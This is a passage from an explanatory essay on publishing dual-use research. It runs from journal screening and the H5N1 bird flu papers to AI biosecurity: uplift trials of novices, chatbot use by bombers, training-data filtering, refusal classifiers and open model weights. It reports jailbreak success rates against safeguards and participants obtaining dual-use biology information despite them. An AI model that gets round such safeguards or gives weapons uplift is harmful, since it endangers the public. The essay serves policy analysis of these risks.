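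The editors said that journals should publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, because science depends on replication. They also said that an editor may sometimes "conclude that the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits" (quoted in Hagendorff), and that the journal should then ask for changes or reject the paper. They did not say how an editor should measure the harm or the benefit, and few editors know much about weapons. The statement also had a political purpose, since many scientists feared that Congress would impose something worse if journals did nothing.

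Later in 2003 a committee of the National Research Council, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, recommended reviewing certain kinds of experiment well before publication and creating an expert board to advise the government. The government announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004, and the board first met in 2005. It could recommend that a journal withhold material but could not require the journal to do so.

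### The two bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams with American government funding submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*. Each group had made a form of the virus that could spread through the air between laboratory animals.

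The government asked the advisory board to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never recommended such a restriction before. The editors would consider the restriction only if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

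Nobody found a workable way to share the details selectively. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February, participants could not agree on who would keep the full papers or who would decide which scientists could read them. They also doubted that the details would stay confidential once laboratories and health ministries in many countries had them.

American law made selective sharing even harder. If an agency held the full papers without classifying them, anyone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act. If it classified them, most foreign scientists could not see them, including those in Asian countries where the virus was circulating. Export rules exempted openly published research, so withholding the details might also have subjected them to export control. NSDD-189 had worked well for decades because nearly all research was clearly either secret or open,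 but the flu papers did not fit either category.

The Dutch government also used export law. It insisted that Fouchier get a licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*, although scientists normally send manuscripts abroad without permission. He applied under protest and received the licence in April.

By then the advisory board had changed its mind. At a meeting in late March, it read revised versions of the papers and heard more about their value to public health. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Members said that the revised papers made the risks clearer and that Fouchier's virus seemed less deadly than many people had assumed. Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in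 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Supporters of publication said that health officials could look for similar changes in samples from birds and get early warning of a pandemic. They also said that other scientists could check the results and use them to test vaccines. Countries that had supplied virus samples felt entitled to know what researchers had learned from them. The findings were also already partly known, since Fouchier had described his at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and colleagues had seen drafts.

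Opponents answered that few countries tested enough birds, or tested them quickly enough, to use the warning. They also worried that if publishing the papers in full encouraged more laboratories to repeat the work, one of them might accidentally release the virus.

The opponents relied heavily on how bad the worst case could be, as Judge Warren had in the *Progressive* case. Their argument was better than his, because repeating a biological experiment takes a good laboratory and a few skilled people, while building a hydrogen bomb takes a whole industry. The skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked is also less of an obstacle for trained virologists.

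The early warning was a real benefit but probably a modest one in 2012, because surveillance was so patchy. The strongest argument for publishing was that nobody could run a system of selective access, so the journals had to choose between printing the details for everyone and keeping them from the health officials who might use them. Nobody is known to have misused either paper, but this is weak evidence that publishing was safe, because the feared disaster was always unlikely.

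### What screening has caught

Few journals have published figures on how many papers they stop. The American Society for Microbiology, whose journals include the *Journal of Virology*, received about 14,000 manuscripts in 2002. Editors gave special attention to roughly 300 that dealt with pathogens on a government list of dangerous agents, and they sent two to the society's full publications board. They therefore referred about one in 7,000 of all manuscripts to the board, while the NSA raised concerns about two in 46.

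The difference is partly due to who reviewed the papers. The NSA employed some of the world's best cryptographers and knew which codes it could break. A journal's reviewers are experts in the science but not in weapons, and they have no secret information to compare a paper with. The NSA also received only cryptography papers, whereas most microbiology papers have nothing to do with dangerous pathogens. Even among the 300 papers on listed pathogens, only two went further.

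The number may be low because there is little to find, because authors leave out worrying details before submitting, or because reviewers miss things. The mousepox paper supports the last explanation. Mousepox was not on the government's list, so an editor who checked only papers on listed pathogens would have let the paper through.

Screening has sometimes changed what a journal printed. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on what seemed to be a new toxin, but the researchers withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment was known to work. They released it after government scientists found that an existing treatment worked. This case was much easier than the H5N1 one because the researchers needed to withhold the sequence only until there was a known treatment, and because the public health officials who needed the information were few and easy to identify.

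### American rules since 2012

The government brought in a more general system while the H5N1 dispute continued. On 29 March 2012, the day the advisory board began its second review of the papers, officials told agencies to search the projects they funded for "dual use research of concern", life-science research that someone could easily misuse to cause serious harm. The policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. Later policies made universities responsible for reviewing their own work and added a separate review for research that might create a pandemic virus.

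In May 2024 the White House combined these rules in one policy, which widened the list of pathogens and was to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined as work that could make an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more easily spread. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order's list of worrying outcomes resembled that in earlier policies. But the order also called for a strategy on research done without federal money, which those policies had not covered. Institutions that broke the new rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years, according to PolicyRisk.

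The replacement took more than 14 months instead of 120 days. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, issued notices in May and June 2025 on carrying out the order. The second covered ending or suspending dangerous gain-of-function projects, according to the agency's announcement of the eventual policy (NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)).

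The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work and for "international research of concern", which University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* describes as research in foreign countries of concern or by foreign entities of concern. Everyone involved in a project, from the researcher to the funding agency, must review it and attest that it falls outside these categories before funding or work can proceed. An independent body will also review potentially dangerous research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. The same page says the policy is not meant to stop researchers from publishing.

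*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the new approach as based on the possible consequences of the research. The biggest change is that officials no longer start from a list of pathogens. The new approach ought to catch a case like mousepox, which a list would miss. But a list is easy to apply because a pathogen is either on it or not, while two sensible reviewers may disagree about what could go badly wrong. A university that could lose its grants for five years has good reason to turn down a project when it is unsure, even if the work is probably harmless.

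Infectious disease and biosafety experts have also objected that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). It is too early to say who is right. The policy has been in place for only a few months, too short a time to show how reviewers will apply it, and any count of rejected projects will leave out research that nobody proposes.

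### Why a journal sees the problem late

By the time an editor receives a manuscript, the experiment is over, everyone in the laboratory knows how it was done, and any new virus is in a freezer. The authors have usually told colleagues about the work and may have presented it at a conference, as Fouchier had. Hellman said of cryptographers that if the government stopped their papers, "they'll give 100 talks before they submit it for publication". An author whose paper is rejected can also try another journal or post it online.

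A funding agency can act before the research begins. It can refuse to pay, ask for a safer experiment that answers the same question, or agree with the researchers on who will see the results. If the H5N1 teams and their funders had agreed on access at the start, they would have had years rather than a few weeks to look for a system of selective access. Researchers also lose much less by changing a plan than by giving up a finished paper, so they have less reason to object.

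The NSA tried this as well. From 1977 it read applications for cryptography grants to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research. In 1980 the agency objected to two proposals. The foundation funded both, but it required the researcher on the first grant to report any results that might need classification and hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the wording of the condition before accepting the second grant, and the two sides negotiated a version acceptable to both.

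Early review has a serious weakness because nobody knows yet what the research will find. The NSA had earlier approved a grant to Ronald Rivest of MIT, who used the money to help develop RSA, a major encryption system. According to the agency's internal history, his proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". A reviewer of the Australian mouse research would have seen a sensible plan for protecting crops, and the researchers could not have warned a funder about the result because it surprised them too.

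Funders also have no power over people who don't want their money. Diffie and Hellman's ideas would have been just as troublesome to the NSA if a private company had paid for them, and voluntary review broke down when many companies entered the field. The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded biology to address the same problem.

Researchers can cover some of the gap by stopping to ask for advice when an experiment gives an alarming result, before they write it up, and recent American policies have expected them to. This works only if a scientist who has just made a striking discovery is willing to report it as a possible danger. Steven Aftergood told Corrigan-Gibbs that such a person is "not a neutral, impartial, disinterested party". A journal editor who has been offered the paper isn't entirely neutral either.

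## Does the history of print apply to AI systems?

Journal editors see a manuscript late, but before other readers do. Nobody can read a chatbot's answers in advance, because a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, writes new text for each question. Its developers can only test the model before release, put limits on it and watch how people use it. How much they should worry depends first on whether users could have found the information elsewhere, as defenders of publication have argued about readers since the lock dispute of the 1850s.

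### From availability to uplift

A model adds little by repeating information that a library or search engine already offers. RAND's 2004 study of government maps found that nearly everything agencies had taken offline was also available elsewhere. But the lock-picking method was in the *Encyclopædia Britannica* for almost twenty years without reaching many thieves, so a tool that finds the right page for people may matter even if the information has long been public.

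Some models also produce information that no library holds. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said that AI had helped compose complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect bacteria. The designs came from specialised models of genetic data, not from a chatbot, but the argument that the information is already available can't apply to them.

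Researchers have since found a way to measure what was being argued about. A RAND-led paper, quoted by Signature Science (2026), defines human uplift studies as studies of how AI affects human performance "relative to a status quo", typically in randomised trials. In a simple version, one group gets a model and the internet, a second group gets only the internet, and both attempt the same task. Uplift is the first group's success rate divided by the second's. If 15 per cent succeed with the model and 10 per cent without it, the uplift is 1.5.

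The second group provides a comparison that the Justice Department lacked in 1997, when it could not tell what bombers would have done without their manuals. Because the participants are volunteers, the trials measure ability but not intent, so they don't show whether anyone would carry out an attack.

Early trials found little clear benefit from using an AI model. In 2024, RAND had teams plan biological attacks on paper and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with a model and those of teams without one. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and the small improvements among those using a model could have been due to chance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that models may help more with digital than physical work.

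Developers nevertheless built their safety rules around uplift. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required stronger safeguards for a model that could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic had a similar threshold for models that could help people with a basic technical background. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own trials contributed to its stricter safety designation for Claude Opus 4, although some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

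OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all increased their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. "Could not rule out" is a low standard of proof, similar to the one Judge Warren applied in the *Progressive* case. The standard is easier to defend for AI companies because a company that restricts its own product does not silence anyone else, and it can loosen the restriction as soon as it has better evidence.

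OpenAI's definition also fixed the comparison at the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The fixed date matters because small increases compound. Suppose five models appear one after another, and each makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed as the one before. None looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but a novice with the fifth model would be about 5.4 times as likely to succeed as a novice with none. A developer who counts last year's chatbots as part of what was already available can approve every model without noticing the total increase.

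### What a chatbot can add to a manual

A manual gives every reader the same text, while a model can select the relevant passage, explain it at the reader's level, answer follow-up questions and suggest why something failed. A good chatbot might therefore help readers who find instructions too hard, as the London bomber David Copeland did with those he downloaded, or who need details that the text omits, as William Powell's *The Anarchist Cookbook* did.

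An AI system might also supply some of the feedback that the designers in the Nth Country Experiment lacked, because it can give an unrequested warning that their committee would have withheld.

Whether this overcomes the barrier of tacit knowledge depends on what knowledge is missing. Some of it is advice missing from the manual that an experienced colleague could give in a sentence, such as what a certain kind of failure usually means. A model may well be able to supply that. The rest is physical skill and trained observation. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that protocols for most of the relevant techniques have been published for decades, so finding instructions was never the hard part. Biologists learn by apprenticeship, and a student may need more than 50 attempts at something as basic as moving a measured amount of liquid.

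Tests suggest that models can already give much of the advice that can be put into words. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took, and the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times. Biology novices who used models scored 28 per cent, slightly more than the experts but about half as much as the models alone.

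That gap is a reason to be careful with test scores. An expert wrote each question and included the facts that another expert would need. A beginner at a laboratory bench has to notice those facts first, and may not know to mention that a liquid is cloudy. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, published a researcher's reflections on this problem. By early 2025 one OpenAI model was outperforming 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could use it to do laboratory work, so the researcher and his colleagues decided to find out.

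### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. The participants had safety training and a four-hour lesson on using LLMs. After that they received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

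Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. The trial measured what the models could do without the developers' safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests.

The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person doesn't show which group was better off, or that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

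Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The LLMs may therefore have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them, but a fivefold effect looks very unlikely for those models and those users. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. However, people with LLMs also did better on other measures. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and 69 per cent of them grew cells, against 55 per cent of the others.

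The cell-growing result weakens the case that tacit knowledge will protect us. Experts had expected this task to be hard without a teacher, because it requires sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, probably because a video can show what someone's hands are doing. Even before chatbots arrived, video may have removed part of the barrier that MacKenzie and Spinardi described for print.

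Participants were also less impressed by the models than outsiders were. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with LLMs came to think them less helpful, while those without grew more confident that LLMs would have helped.

Participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder in these respects. But 40 per cent of the LLM group never showed a model a picture of their work, and a more practised user might have got more help from the models. Hong and colleagues say that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

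### Was it the hands or the advice?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), working for SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the trial participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given bad advice. They disagree with the many readers who took the trial as proof that a chatbot user still needs laboratory skill to make a virus.

They looked closely at one stage that began with a decision people could make entirely on a computer, before any work at the bench. In the original analysis, 56 people in the LLM group seemed to have made the right choice, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) went on to succeed, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested the right components along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went to the bench with a plan that could have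 worked, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded.

The true effect of skill probably lies between those figures, because people who got the decision right may also have been more careful in the manual work. Still, the reanalysis shows that a good part of the failure came from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. If they are right, the trial already understates what a novice could do with a current model. However, correct answers to last year's questions don't show how novices would perform in the laboratory, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

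Zhang and colleagues gave 57 biology novices problems they could solve on a computer, without laboratory work, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets where a comparison was possible, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. This study and the laboratory trial used several of the same 2025 models, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of newer technology.

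People with scientific training are also a concern, not only novices. Aum Shinrikyo's chemists had university degrees. In a trial Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates drew up plans for causing a biological catastrophe. They averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, but none of the plans was fully viable. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's view that people of middling ability, in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", gain most from new information. Someone with a biology degree is much more likely to be in that zone than a philosophy student.

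AI still seems to help less with laboratory work than with other parts of research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that real laboratory work includes failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built from the tidy pictures in scientific papers may miss.

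The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because they thought skill is just one of the things an attacker lacks. These are opinions, and the forecasters in a companion study to the trial had expected 27 per cent of the LLM group to finish the core tasks, about five times the share that did.

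### Attacks in which someone consulted a chatbot

On 1 January 2025, the day of the New Orleans attack, an American soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a rented truck outside a Las Vegas hotel. He died, and seven other people had minor injuries. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity.

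OpenAI replied with the argument from availability, which is fairly persuasive in this case. Livelsberger belonged to the Army's Special Forces, whose manuals Powell copied, so he had probably already received better instruction than a chatbot provided.

In May 2025 Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. In its case against an alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, the FBI said that Park had sent Bartkus materials and that records from an AI chat application showed Bartkus researching explosives. The chatbot was therefore one of several sources of help, and the public record doesn't show how the attack would have gone without it.

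Chat records are better evidence than a manual on a suspect's shelf because they show what he asked, when he asked it and what answer he got. An investigator can compare the answers with the device and with what a search engine would have found.

### Controls and their counterparts in print

Developers can remove dangerous material from the text a model learns from, much as Smyth and Groves cut their report line by line before it was printed. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this method in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several fairly small models from scratch, some on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The filtered models also resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing material afterwards, far better than models that had learned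 it and then been trained to suppress it.

But the filtered models could still use such information if someone supplied it during a conversation, so a user who already had a manual could get a model's help in understanding it. That limits what filtering can achieve, because much of a chatbot's advantage over a manual is that it can tutor the reader.

A model's refusal is closer to a bookseller declining to sell. Developers train models to turn down dangerous requests and add classifiers that check questions and answers. The measured effects vary widely. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. That does not by itself show that the safeguards failed, because most dual-use biology has ordinary purposes and a model that refused all of it would be useless to students.

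Anthropic reported in 2025 that new classifiers had cut the success rate of attempts to defeat its safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent in its own tests. The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests and raised computing costs by almost a quarter. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would mean 3,800 more refusals. Librarians had the same kind of concern when officials proposed to question readers. The trade-off is reasonable if the classifiers work as well against determined people outside the company, which Anthropic can't fully establish from its own tests.

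Developers can also reserve some abilities for vetted users. In 2012, officials and journals wanted to limit the full bird flu papers to vetted readers but could not, partly because anyone who received a paper could pass it on. A company that runs a model on its own computers has more control, because users can copy the model's answers but not the model itself. The company can give a vaccine researcher permissions that other customers lack, keep a record of what she asks and withdraw her access later.

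Britain is trying something of this kind on a large scale. Hindustan Times reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Google DeepMind aims to provide trusted access to its models. Somebody still has to decide whom to trust, which was the other question nobody could settle in 2012. Nobody seems to have published a measurement yet of how much vetting reduces misuse.

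All of these arrangements except filtering depend on the developer keeping the model to itself. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable computers. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't see what people ask the copies, correct mistakes in them or take them back. The nearest counterpart in print is the nerve-agent patent of 1974, which officials could remove from British libraries but not from the companies that had bought copies. Filtering is most useful for published models because its effect is copied along with the weights.

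Keeping a model's weights private may only delay the spread of its capabilities. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) warns that smaller and cheaper models will be less visible to regulators and harder to control, and could cause irreversible harm. He cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in five years, which many more groups could afford. The delay is still useful if people use it to prepare vaccines or improve the screening of laboratory orders.

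### Does publishing AI research help defenders?

Developers were already arguing about whether to release model weights in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs, but held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to write fake news and fake reviews. It called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker before telling the public.

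Critics drew on the same field to argue the opposite. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding the original was futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published code for it so that others could study the threat. Hagendorff noted that websites were already offering such tools in a form that took no skill to use. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

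Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had chosen a poor comparison. A published software flaw can usually be repaired quickly, but many uses of AI exploit people's ordinary habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change.

Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that defenders could simply detect AI's output. When Grover's developers removed the fake articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, so a forger with access to the detector could use it to pick the fakes most likely to escape detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, and accepted that the other benefits of open science could still justify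 publication.

They point out that different parts of a release help different people. An original idea mostly helps capable researchers who had not thought of it. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model. A developer can therefore publish a paper and keep the weights private, much as Tartaglia printed his theory but kept his firing tables for people he chose. In 2022 Shevlane developed this into a proposal for "structured access", under which people use a model through the developer's service without receiving the weights.

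The main reply since then has come from researchers who favour open models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics had rarely shown how much risk such models add beyond that of existing technology, including search engines. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency took a similar view that July, recommending that the government monitor open models but not restrict them yet.

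This was a fair criticism of the evidence in 2024, when nobody had run a laboratory trial nearly as large as Hong's. But comparing one model at a time has the same weakness as using a baseline that moves every year, because each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little to the last one. Shevlane and Dafoe had rejected that excuse for papers and asked researchers to choose a rule for the whole field.

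Their analysis also suggests that one rule won't suit every ability a model has. If a model finds a flaw in a program, the developer can use the same answer to fix it, but defending against a biological virus made with a model's instructions may require a vaccine that takes years to develop.
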